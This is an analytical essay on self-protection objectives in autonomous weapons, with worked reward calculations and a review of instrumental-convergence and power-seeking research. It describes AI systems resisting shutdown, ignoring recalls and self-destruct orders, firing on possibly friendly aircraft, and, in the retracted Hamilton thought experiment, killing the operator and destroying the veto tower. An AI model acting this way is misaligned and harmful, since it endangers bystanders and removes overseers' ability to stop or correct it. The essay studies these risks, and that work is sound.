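# Self-protection in autonomous weapons and the risk of goals beyond the mission

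## What a self-protection objective is and when a goal goes beyond the mission

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Once someone activates it, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target and attacks when the two match, so the person who activated it may not know which object it will hit, when or where. The definition does not depend on the weapon's appearance or software. A News, a Turkish news channel, explains that some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence, while the pilot of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about force.

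Enemies shoot at weapons, jam them and try to capture them, so engineers have good reasons to make some weapons protect themselves. A self-protection objective is a rule, reward term or learned aim that makes a system act to avoid its own loss, damage, capture or shutdown. Much of the resulting behaviour is routine, such as an aircraft releasing flares. But a weapon's own commanders may order it to shut down, and it may be able to protect itself with live ammunition. A weapon that acts to preserve itself might therefore leave the task its commanders gave it, and even kill people whom nobody meant it to attack.

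### One drone and one radar

Suppose an air force sends a reusable armed drone to destroy an air-defence radar. The drone resembles the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft made by Kratos. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) describe the Valkyrie as having a range of 3,000 miles and weapons for defensive fire. The hypothetical drone carries missiles for the strike and a small interceptor to stop missiles aimed at it. It also has a radio link for the operator override, a human command that stops, recalls or redirects the weapon.

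The commander knows that a radar is somewhere in the area but not exactly where, so he or she specifies a model of radar, a box 40 kilometres on each side, a window of two hours and a maximum of one strike. Destroying the radar is the mission objective, what the weapon has to achieve. The radar model, box, window and single strike are the mission parameters, the limits that humans set on how it may do so. The same four kinds of limit (target types, area, duration and number of engagements) appear in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The draft would also have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own parameters without a human, and that people can deactivate it in time. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon that cannot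 finish an engagement within the intended time and area to break off or get further input from the operator.

Whether this drone counts as autonomous depends on who picks the target. If an operator had chosen one particular radar beforehand, the Department would class the drone as semi-autonomous. Naming only a model of radar is not enough, because the drone then chooses which radar of that model to attack. Before take-off, an operator cannot select a missile that the enemy has not yet fired, so a drone that fires its interceptor at incoming missiles without an operator's approval has an autonomous function even if a human selected the radar. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair of the UN group took a similar view in September 2026, saying that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers mainly built it to do.

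Many writers describe the same differences in terms of a loop. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, roughly equates "human in the loop" with the semi-autonomous class and "human on the loop" with autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. The example drone counts as a supervised weapon as long as its radio link works.

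The example is fairly mild because the target is a radar. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), counts military radars among objects that are military by nature. A military radar is much less likely to have become a protected civilian object by the time of the strike than, say, a bus that soldiers borrowed that morning. A good part of the danger to bystanders therefore comes from what the drone does on its way to the radar and back.

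Engineers can program that behaviour line by line, or they can train it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The reward is a number that the training software issues after each step, for instance 100 when the simulated radar blows up and 0 otherwise. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the drone observes to what it does. A training episode is one complete run, from launch to a defined end such as a landing, a crash or the expiry of the two hours, after which the simulator resets. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

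G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

where r is the reward at each step, T is the last step of the episode and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less. Two features of this sum matter for self-protection. A mission parameter to which nobody has attached a number does not enter G, so breaking it costs the policy nothing. And the sum stops at T: whatever happens to the drone after the episode has no direct effect on the score.

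### Why designers want it, and how it gets in

The most obvious reason to protect a drone is that a destroyed one cannot strike the radar. Drones are also expensive to replace. Kratos has claimed that it can build Valkyries for $2 million to $5 million apiece, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues note is less than a crewed aircraft or most traditional drones cost, though still too much to lose one on every sortie. A third reason is that an enemy who recovers a drone more or less intact can study its sensors and software. But an objective of avoiding capture can conflict with an objective of surviving, since the surest way to keep a stranded drone out of enemy hands may be to blow it up. The UN group's draft lists self-destruct mechanisms among the ways of ending a weapon's operation.

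Cheap, expendable drones need little self-protection. A loitering munition circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, so it only has to survive until impact. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, is a partial exception because it can fly home for reuse if it finds none. Designers do not want unlimited self-protection in more expensive machines either. Part of the Valkyrie's purpose is to take on attacks that would otherwise put a crewed aircraft at risk, which it cannot do if it puts its own safety first.

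Designers can write the behaviour as a fixed rule that fires the interceptor at any object the warning sensor classes as an incoming missile. A programmer can read, test and delete the rule. It doesn't weigh the drone's survival against anything else, so its only exceptions are those somebody included. If nobody added "only inside the box", the drone will also fire outside it.

A reward term for survival works differently, because it trades the drone's survival against the mission's success. Suppose trainers give 100 points for destroying the radar and subtract L points if the drone is lost. On its final approach, the drone has a 70% chance of destroying the radar and a 50% chance of being shot down, while turning back earns nothing and risks nothing. Pressing on is then worth 70 − 0.5L points on average. If L is 50, the average is 45 and a well-trained policy attacks. If L is 200, the average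 is −30 and the policy turns back, leaving the radar intact. The switch happens at L = 140. These figures are invented, but real trainers face the same kind of choice. Engineers who chose 200 would have trained the drone to abandon its mission whenever the odds look like this, without ever giving it that instruction.

Self-protection can also arise without a rule or a survival term. In one example, L is zero and the drone has two routes to the radar. The direct route passes a missile battery and gets the drone there 60% of the time. A detour gets it there 90% of the time but incurs a 10-point fuel penalty. If every drone that arrives destroys the radar, the direct route scores an average of 60 points and the detour scores 0.9 × 100 − 10, or 80. Training will favour the detour, and an observer will see a drone that avoids being shot down. Survival here is an instrumental goal, which is a goal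 pursued because it helps to achieve another. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share certain instrumental goals, including survival.

An instrumental goal has no line of code that an engineer could delete. It lasts as long as future reward depends on the drone being intact. Under this reward, that dependence ends when the radar explodes, and the drone could then crash without reducing G. The makers of a reusable drone would add points for landing at base, which would make the drone's survival useful for the flight home too.

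An observer on the ground cannot tell whether a rule, a survival term or the mission reward produced a detour. Finding out requires reading the code, or changing the reward and checking whether the detour goes away.

### Three grades of behaviour

How far self-protection goes is a separate matter from where it came from. Three grades are enough to sort the evidence.

1. Protective action inside the mission parameters. The drone shoots down a missile or flies around a battery, within its box and its two hours, and goes home when the operator recalls it.
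2. Protective action that breaks the parameters or resists an order. To shake off a missile, the drone leaves the box and crosses a town at low level. Or it fires its spare strike missile at the crew of a launcher, who were never on its target list. Or it flies on after a genuine recall, because the way home passes the battery.
3. A standing aim of survival that persists across missions. The radar is destroyed, the drone has landed and no mission is loaded, and it still acts to prevent technicians from switching it off or replacing its software. It does the same after the next sortie, which had a quite different task.

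A goal beyond the mission, as used here, is an aim that leads a system to break its mission parameters, resist a valid order or persist after the mission ends. Such goals begin at grade 2. States already treat grade 1 as ordinary. At the UN group's September 2026 session, Türkiye stated its understanding that the text on human control does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a human authorised in advance. The U.S. Department of Defense does not require its senior review for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided they fire at equipment.

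The grades measure how far an act departs from what humans authorised, not how much harm it does. A drone that strays 200 metres outside its box for ten seconds is at grade 2, though it may have hurt nobody. Killing a launcher's crew would be grade 1 if the commander had authorised return fire on any launcher that locks on to the drone. Loose limits can make almost any protective act count as authorised, so a grade means little unless one knows how tightly the commander set them.

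The word "valid" matters too, because an enemy may forge a recall signal. The Department's directive calls for weapons that resist interference by unauthorised parties, so a drone that ignores a forged recall is working as its makers intended. But the check that rejects forged orders can also reject real ones, for example when jamming garbles the authentication code, and to the operator that would look very much like disobedience.

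Grade 3 is the hardest to establish. Observing one mission is not enough, because a drone that protects itself throughout a mission may be doing so only for the sake of that mission. The behaviour has to continue when survival no longer serves any task. Ordinary training gives no direct incentive for this, since G stops at the end of the episode. That is somewhat reassuring but doesn't rule the behaviour out. A policy that avoided damage in every state it encountered in training may go on avoiding it in the hangar, because it was never trained to do anything else there. Training would also create a direct incentive if each episode combined several missions, which is a natural choice for a reusable drone.

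Any of the three sources can lead to grade 2. A fixed rule reaches it without any learning if its author gave the rule priority over the recall command. An instrumental goal may stay at grade 1 if every useful way of surviving lies within the limits.

### Errors that look like self-protection

Military vocabulary is of limited help in distinguishing a goal from a mistake. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Its definition of failure covers human error, coding errors, malfunctions, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. Both categories suit an organisation that wants fewer such events whatever their cause. A drone that killed a launcher crew to save itself could fall under either category, as could each of the following cases.

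In a misclassification, the drone's sensor labels a friendly helicopter as an incoming missile, and the drone fires its interceptor. In a malfunction, a control surface jams and the receiver fails, so the drone drifts out of its assigned area and doesn't respond to the recall. With a badly written mission reward, the drone destroys a second radar because its trainers gave 100 points for every radar destroyed and forgot to encode the limit of one strike. The second strike breaks the mission parameters, but the drone would have made it even if nobody had been shooting at it.

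One way to tell these cases apart is to change one thing and run the situation again. The attack on the helicopter stops once the sensor has the right label, the drone comes home once its receiver is repaired, and the second radar survives once the reward is corrected and the system retrained. If the drone has a self-protection objective, the behaviour should appear when the drone is in danger and fade as the danger passes. In a learned system the behaviour may also change form, so that a drone whose interceptor the testers have disabled tries to escape or uses jamming. Testers can run these comparisons repeatedly in a simulator. Investigators with one wreck and a damaged flight recorder usually cannot, so incidents from real wars tend to be harder to grade than experiments.

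Some cases belong under two headings. A survival term of 200 points when 50 would have been enough is a badly written reward, but it is also a self-protection objective because it makes the drone pursue its own survival. The helicopter case is also mixed. The sensor mislabeled the helicopter, but the drone fired only because somebody had written a rule to protect the drone. The helicopter's crew could die even though the rule ran as its author intended and no aim went beyond the mission.

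## The theoretical argument that a mission makes survival useful

A drone trained to strike a radar, with no reward for surviving, can still learn to fly around a missile battery, because it cannot strike the radar if it is shot down first. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that almost any goal would give a capable machine a similar reason to protect itself. If they are right, engineers cannot prevent self-protection simply by leaving it out of the reward.

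Omohundro (2008) chose a chess-playing robot as his example because it seems harmless. He argued that without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines, and take resources without regard for anyone else's safety. He presented the paper at a conference in Memphis where Ron Arkin had spoken about the ethics of military robots. According to the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Arkin had suggested that some listeners would rather hear about chess machines, and Omohundro told them that even those could do harm.

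A system with a goal takes the actions most likely to achieve it. A robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play once someone switches it off, so it rates allowing this as a very bad move, even if it has no fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the idea to friends. An earlier essay, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), extends the example to killing. If the robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist becomes a useful step, because the robot's score counts only chess and includes no penalty for murder.

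Omohundro's reason for thinking that machines would weigh outcomes this way came from economics. An agent's expected utility is the average of the scores it assigns to possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to remove such flaws until they behaved as if they maximised expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes in his proofs that agents maximise expected utility, but he doubts that pressure to remove such flaws would make them do so. The dispute matters less for a weapon trained by reinforcement learning, because training pushes the policy towards a higher expected score.

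Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is useful in this way, he argued, only if the final goal extends some way into the future and the agent can help achieve it by continuing to exist. He also thought Omohundro's word "drive" was misleading, because people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

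Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The system plans, meaning that it selects actions by their predicted results.
2. Its model of the world includes its own loss or shutdown.
3. It has actions that make loss or shutdown more or less likely.
4. Surviving raises the expected success of its mission.
5. No cost of surviving outweighs that gain.

Bostrom mainly had in mind a superintelligence, which would reason far better than any human. The premises about planning, modelling and acting are easy to accept for such a system. Whether each premise holds for a weapon depends on what its engineers build into it.

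### Testing the premises on three machines

Three systems show how much the answer can vary: a loitering munition that destroys itself when it hits its target, the reusable drone sent against the radar, and a hypothetical campaign planner. The planner is a program on a headquarters server that spends sixty days assigning aircraft, jammers and fuel to targets.

A munition that flies a fixed search pattern and dives at the first match doesn't plan, so an argument about goals doesn't apply to it. The reusable drone's trained policy is harder to classify. In flight it may only turn observations into actions, without looking ahead, but training favoured whatever behaviour led to high scores. The policy can therefore act as if it had planned, at least in the kinds of situation that training covered. The campaign planner compares the predicted results of thousands of schedules, which is planning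 in the full sense.

Critics of the chess robot example have questioned whether the machine's model includes its own loss. A program's search space is the set of possibilities it can consider, which for a chess program are board positions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post, objects that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space, so more computing power would never lead it to guard its own plug. That seems right about chess programs and is probably right about many weapons. The campaign planner's model may include every radar in the theatre but not the server the planner runs on, in which case no schedule can score better for protecting that server.

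The objection weakens as engineers put more into the model. A simulator that trains the reusable drone to fly past a missile battery has to represent the drone's destruction, but it doesn't have to represent a recall or a technician with a laptop. The drone might therefore learn a great deal about missiles without learning anything about shutdown.

The systems also differ in what they can do to protect themselves. A munition in its final dive can swerve a little. The reusable drone can take a detour, run away or fire its interceptor, but it can resist a recall only if the software lets the policy decide whether to obey. The campaign planner can't physically stop anyone from unplugging it, but it could assign an air-defence battery to the headquarters that houses its server, and a staff officer reading the schedule would probably not find that odd.

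The argument fails on the fourth premise for the munition, because the munition succeeds by destroying itself. The drone's need to survive ends with the strike or the landing. The campaign planner has the most to lose. Suppose it expects to gain 5 points a day and someone shuts it down after day 10, with 50 days left. It then misses out on 250 points. The weight of that loss depends on the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99 per day, the missing days are worth about 196 points as seen from day 10. With γ at 0.5, they are worth about 5, and the planner has little reason to resist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a short planning horizon among the ways to limit an AI system's ability to form dangerous plans, and this calculation shows one reason a short horizon might help.

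The argument also depends on what has to survive. Bostrom noted that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any one machine. If a backup server can take over the campaign within a minute, losing the first server does almost no harm to the campaign. Shutting down every copy would still do as much harm as shutting down a system with no backup.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes this dependence using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary only if some end is to come about. On his account, survival becomes necessary for a machine given an end that people have imposed on it, a long period of pursuing that end, and a particular environment. Weapon makers control the end and have considerable control over the period, but the enemy strongly influences the environment.

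The last thing to check is whether self-protection is worth the resources it uses. In the earlier example, the detour was worth the 10 points deducted for fuel. If the deduction had been 40 points, the direct route would have scored better and the trained drone would have flown past the battery, even though surviving would still have been useful.

The gain from surviving is not always small when the mission is small. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent that has to make 32 paperclips finishes them and then keeps checking that there are 32, because each check slightly raises its confidence and has no downside. The military equivalent would be a drone that keeps circling a burning radar to make sure it is destroyed. Real drones run low on fuel, so they would have to stop. The example also applies only if the goal is about the state of the world, which the system can be unsure of. If the simulator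 gives 100 points as soon as the radar explodes, the system has nothing left to check.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) formalized part of the argument using Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of a set of states, actions that move an agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy maximizes the discounted sum of rewards. They proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options open is optimal for most reward functions. Many worlds in which the agent can be destroyed or shut down have these symmetries.

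In a simple example, a drone can end up permanently in one of four places: at its base, over the sea, over a ridge, or in pieces on the ground. While it is flying, it can still reach any of them, but once destroyed it stays destroyed. If four different rewards are randomly assigned to these outcomes, destruction gets the largest one in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the optimal policy keeps the drone intact, provided it doesn't discount later rewards too steeply. None of the rewards is for survival itself, but destruction rules out the other three outcomes, and the largest reward is more likely to be among those three.

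*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal explanation of the theory, makes the same point using three agents with unrelated goals: paperclips, blue pixels on a webcam, and people looking happy. Each agent can better achieve its goal if it resists shutdown.

"Most" here refers to the versions of a reward function that result from shuffling its rewards among the states. The theorems establish that most of these versions favour open options, but they don't give the probability that a particular machine will behave in a particular way. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a preprint that otherwise defends the case for worry, stresses that the result does not cover every reward function. The makers of a loitering munition choose a reward from the remaining quarter, because they want the munition to destroy itself by striking a radar.

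The theorems also concern optimal policies, and training may never find one. Clark describes later work in which Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to get closer to trained systems. They argued that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is also mathematical, with no experiments to support it, and it assumes that the agent has learned such a goal.

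Tarsney thinks these theorems are valuable but too narrow to establish Bostrom's general claim. They assume that the agent maximises a sum of rewards spread over time, and they make strong assumptions about its surroundings. One of the earlier results, for example, requires a world divided into separate regions, with fixed rules for how resources grow in each. The assumption about rewards is less of a problem for a weapon trained by reinforcement learning, since its trainers do maximise a discounted sum of rewards. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad asks whether such theorems support fears of an existential catastrophe and, by Tarsney's account, finds that they don't support them strongly. That conclusion leaves open whether a drone might ignore a recall, because doing so requires much less than causing a catastrophe.

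### Gallow's objection and the replies

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes the inference from "survival would be useful" to "the machine will pursue survival". He points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take up time that he values more and would probably fail. Whether an agent pursues something depends on what it would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed and what else it could do. This is the premise about trade-offs, and Gallow thinks that people who say a machine "will be incentivised" to do something tend to overlook it.

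He then asks what one could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if one knew nothing about her desires. He draws the desires at random, favouring no outcome over any other, and works out which choices they would make rational. Random desires are exactly as likely to favour either of two options. With three or more options, or several decisions in a row, certain leanings appear. Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. In many simple cases she also leans towards keeping her present desires and, other things equal, towards choices that allow her more choices later.

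Gallow finds no tendency towards survival. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to many further decisions and the safe option leads to none, random desires make her more likely to pull the trigger. A preference for keeping options open, which is roughly what Turner and colleagues proved, therefore does not always favour staying alive.

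The leanings Gallow does find can be weak. In one example, Sia's chances of choosing each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow compares this to asking someone to pick a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick it.

Gallow's argument seriously weakens the claim that almost any goal leads to self-protection. It weakens the case for concern about a particular weapon much less, because designers don't choose a weapon's reward at random. Gallow sets aside the possibility that a system trained for a task is more likely to have that task as its goal than an arbitrary one. For a drone that earns 100 points by destroying a radar, analysts should calculate whether surviving increases its expected reward in the airspace where it operates.

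Clark replies to Gallow that if achieving a goal takes time, a shutdown before that time is up makes the goal less likely to be achieved, whatever other agents might want. This argument doesn't depend on a distribution over possible goals. Clark admits that it shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and he describes it as an incentive, not a prediction. He also limits it to agents that treat their goal as settled and see nothing to gain from human correction. An agent that is unsure of its goal may do better by letting a person switch it off, as researchers have shown with a model called the off-switch game.

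Tarsney keeps the assumption that goals are random and still defends part of the original claim. He represents an agent's choices as a finite decision tree and shows that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. But he also proves that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power unless we know what the agent wants. He thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A drone with one interceptor and a few hours of fuel is far from having such power, so his partial defence barely applies to it.

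In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad agrees with Gallow and adds that some of these arguments may depend heavily on technical assumptions about how a system is built. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, is much more worried than Thorstad about self-preserving machines, but he also traces the incentive to a combination of goal, environment and available actions. The general thesis is therefore a reason to check each weapon design, and the check has to use that design's own numbers.

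### Which part of the reward resists which order

A reward with three terms is enough to show how such a check works. The drone receives M points if it destroys the target and w points if it survives to the end of the episode. It loses c points if it harms somebody it should not have attacked. Researchers sometimes add survival bonuses like w when they train simulated aircraft.

Suppose the operator recalls the drone on its final approach, with the same odds as in the earlier example and a safe flight home. If M is 100, flying on is worth 70 + 0.5w and obeying is worth w, so the trained policy ignores the recall if w is below 140. With no survival term, it gives up 70 points by obeying and still has a strong incentive to fly on. That incentive comes from the mission term M, and raising the survival term w weakens it.

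The drone also began abandoning its attack without any order when w reached 140. The threshold is the same because turning back unprompted and obeying a recall involve the same flight, and the reward does not depend on whether an order arrived. In this situation, therefore, no value of w makes the drone follow its operator's orders both to attack and to return. With w below 140 it attacks even when its operator recalls it, and with w above 140 it returns even when its operator wants the attack.

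Under other orders, w matters instead of M. Suppose the drone has destroyed the radar and come down in enemy territory, with a 20% chance that its own side will recover it, and the operator orders it to blow itself up. Obeying earns nothing more, while refusing is worth 0.2w, so the drone resists the order if w is positive. M no longer matters because the radar has already been destroyed.

The operator might instead order the drone to hold its position near a missile battery and draw fire away from a crewed aircraft, with a 40% risk of losing the drone. Counting only survival, holding is worth 0.6w and leaving is worth w, so the reward for survival again favors disobeying. If trainers treat holding position as the mission and reward it with 100 points whether or not the drone survives, the drone stays as long as w is below 250.

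| Order | Effect of the mission term M | Effect of the survival term w |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before the strike | Resists | Favours, if going home is safer than pressing on |
| Self-destruction | Resists only if the drone could still reach its target | Resists |
| Holding position under fire | Favours if holding is the mission, resists if it prevents the strike | Resists |

The condition on recall matters in practice. If the way home passes a missile battery and the way ahead is clear, w also gives the weapon a reason to resist the recall, as the other term does.

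### Firing at something that may be harmless

Self-protection puts bystanders at risk most directly when the drone cannot tell what is approaching it. Let q be the probability that an approaching object is hostile. For simplicity, assume that a hostile object would certainly destroy the drone and that firing certainly removes the threat. Assume also that the drone has completed its strike, so only w and c are at stake.

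If the drone fires, it survives and collects w, but with probability 1 − q it has harmed someone innocent and loses c. Firing is therefore worth w − (1 − q)c. If it holds fire, it survives only when the object was harmless, which is worth (1 − q)w. Firing has the higher value when qw is greater than (1 − q)c, or

q > c/(w + c).

With w at 10 and c at 90, the drone fires once it is more than 90% sure that the object is hostile. With both at 90, it fires once it is more than 50% sure. The policy would then fire at an object that had a 45% chance of being a friendly helicopter, and that decision would be correct under its reward. People face the same uncertainty, as Patriot air-defence crews did when they shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

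The mission changes the threshold even if w stays the same. Suppose the object appears on the way to the radar, when the expected value of the strike is still V points. Losing the drone now means losing w + V points, so the condition for firing becomes q > c/(w + V + c). If the drone will have a 70% chance of earning its 100 points once it gets past the object, V is 70. With w at 10 and c at 90, the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.53. With the same settings, the drone fires at a much lower q on the way to its target than on the way back.

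Even without the survival term, the effect remains. With w at zero and V at 70, the threshold is 90/160, or about 0.56. This illustrates Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, since the mission alone makes the drone worth protecting, at some risk to whoever is in the approaching object. Once the radar is gone, V and w are both zero and the drone has no incentive to fire.

More realistic assumptions change these figures. If a hostile object would hit the drone only half the time, the threshold for w = 90 and c = 90 after the strike rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. The estimate of q may also be wrong, and a sensor that overstates the danger leads to shots that the true q would not justify. The worst case is a simulator that doesn't register harm to bystanders. This makes c effectively zero, so the formula favors firing whenever there is any chance that the object is hostile. Omohundro's chess robot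 likewise killed the roboticist because its objective gave no weight to harming people.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story of this kind at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It earned points for destroying them, but a human operator could veto attacks and sometimes did. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. After its trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose points, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the vetoes.

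Newspapers around the world reported this as a real test. In early June the society published a correction after Hamilton told it that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such a simulation and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokeswoman also denied that any such simulation had taken place. The story is therefore no evidence of what a trained drone has done, but it does offer an argument whose assumptions can be checked.

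First, the drone would have to observe something that connects the operator with the vetoes. An ordinary policy for attacking missile sites might receive radar signals, terrain data and a single "go" or "no go" input. Those inputs don't show that the "no go" comes from a person in a particular building. The simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as objects that the drone can locate.

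The drone would also have to be able to attack them, so its software must accept a friendly position as a target. Destroying them must help the drone score. If the weapon stays locked until a "go" arrives, killing the operator ends the approvals, and the drone scores nothing from then on. Attacking them helps only if the drone is allowed to fire when it receives no reply, or can fire despite a "no go". In Hamilton's account, the operator approves each attack, so the drone must have been able to fire without the approval it was supposed to wait for.

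A policy trained by trial and error learns an action because it tried that action, or something close to it, and its score went up. During training, the drone would have had to hit the operator more or less by accident and then collect points for sites the operator would have vetoed, often enough for the training software to learn the pattern. A system that plans with an explicit model could find this strategy without trying it first, but only if somebody had built the operator, the tower and the effect of losing them into the model.

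Under these assumptions, the incentive is easy to calculate. If there are ten missile sites worth 100 points each and the operator vetoes three of them, an obedient drone scores 700. A drone that kills the operator and then destroys every site scores 1,000, minus any penalty its trainers set for the killing. With a penalty of 500, killing the operator leaves the drone with 500 points, fewer than it would get by obeying. But that penalty doesn't apply to destroying the communication tower, so a drone that destroys the tower and then every site still scores 1,000.

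This sum does not include the drone's survival. The operator does not threaten to destroy the drone or switch it off, and a veto only lowers its score. Adding a survival term would probably protect the operator, because attacking one's own base is dangerous, and so is flying up to missile sites. With M at zero and w at 200, the best policy would be to stay well away from the sites, and the vetoes would not lower the drone's score. Hamilton's drone has no self-protection objective if we test for one by changing one thing and running the case again, because its attack would disappear if the vetoes stopped, however much danger the drone was in.

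A survival term could lead the drone to attack its operator in a different scenario, where the operator is about to order the drone to blow itself up and the drone would gain w by silencing the radio link. Hamilton's scenario is in one way more troubling, because it needs only a reward for destroying targets, which anyone who trains an armed drone by reinforcement learning is likely to include.

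## How self-protection emerges in reinforcement learning

Colonel Hamilton's drone was hypothetical, but researchers have trained many simulated agents to dodge missiles and win dogfights. In one small experiment, they gave an agent a way to disable its own off-switch. Some of the rewards that taught these agents to protect themselves include no obvious term for survival.

Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random, so a simulated drone soon flies into the ground. The training software adds up the reward that followed each action and makes the actions with better totals more likely. After many thousands of episodes, the dives that led to crashes have become rare. This happens as long as episodes with a crash score lower than episodes without one, even if the drone has no concept of its own destruction.

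Engineers can train a drone to protect itself by adding a survival bonus, which is a small reward for every step on which it is still flying, or a penalty when the enemy destroys it. The drone can also learn to protect itself without either one if a crash ends the episode, because it then loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. That loss was enough to teach the drone in the earlier example to fly around a missile battery.

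Survival bonuses are common outside military research. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) notes that many papers and benchmark tasks for simulated movement use one, called an "alive bonus". Because longer flights score higher, a bonus means the software can start learning long before it first hits a radar by luck. With 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a drone that crashes after 10 steps collects about 9.6 points, and one that stays up for 100 steps collects about 63.

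### A bonus that stops the attack

Suppose that destroying the radar earns 50 points and ends the episode, each step alive adds 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.99. A drone in position to strike scores 50 if it attacks now. If it circles forever, it scores 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a well-trained policy will never attack.

Real drones run out of fuel, so suppose the episode stops after 30 steps. The drone can now collect 29 bonuses, worth 25.3 points after discounting, and strike on the last step, when the 50-point reward is worth 37.4. The total is about 63, still more than the 50 points for striking immediately, so the drone circles near its target for almost the whole mission and then attacks. It stays within its mission parameters, but the radar can guide missiles at other aircraft until the drone strikes.

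Waiting for one more step earns the bonus and shrinks the 50 points to 49.5. Delay therefore stops paying once the bonus falls below 0.5 a step, with or without the time limit. In general, waiting pays if

b > (1 − γ)M

where b is the bonus per step and M is the reward for the mission. If the trainers raise γ to 0.999, the threshold falls to 0.05. A bonus that looks negligible beside a 50-point mission can then keep the drone from carrying it out.

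Danger reduces the drone's incentive to delay. If the enemy has a 2% chance of shooting it down on every step it waits, the bonus above which it delays rises from 0.5 to about 1.5, so a drone with a bonus of 1 attacks immediately. The same policy could therefore attack promptly over a battlefield but keep waiting in quiet airspace. If the drone can find somewhere safer to wait, it may delay over the battlefield too.

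A penalty for destruction has a different effect because it depends on risk and only slightly on time. A drone that loses 200 points when the enemy shoots it down earns no points by circling out of reach. Discounting does give it a reason to postpone a loss it cannot avoid, since 200 points lost 50 steps from now count as only about 121.

### A cost that makes crashing worthwhile

Trainers who want a quick strike may drop the bonus and subtract 1 point for every step. If the radar is 60 steps away, the drone loses about 45 points on the flight and gains about 27 for the strike, after discounting, a total of roughly −18. A drone that crashes on its first step loses at most 1 point. Training will therefore favour crashing whenever the target is more than about 40 steps away, unless the trainers add a large enough penalty for the crash. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*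 warns that earlier papers had not stressed this danger enough.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces the problems with both the bonus and the penalty to the end of the episode. Training software usually estimates the value of a situation from the reward it brings and the estimated value of the next situation. After the last step there is no next situation, so the software implicitly uses zero. If every other reward is positive, zero is the worst possible value, and the agent learns to avoid ending the episode. If every other reward is negative, zero is the best possible value, and the agent tries to end the episode.

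The end of an episode has a value of zero whether the agent succeeded or failed. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that an agent with positive rewards may therefore put off success, and one with negative rewards may return to a failure it has already found. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test for such biases. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. In one version the agent earns 1 point for every step, and in the other it loses 1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long episodes does well in the first version and badly in the second.

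A drone that refuses to land may have learned this from how its training software fills in a missing number, rather than from a reward meant to encourage survival.

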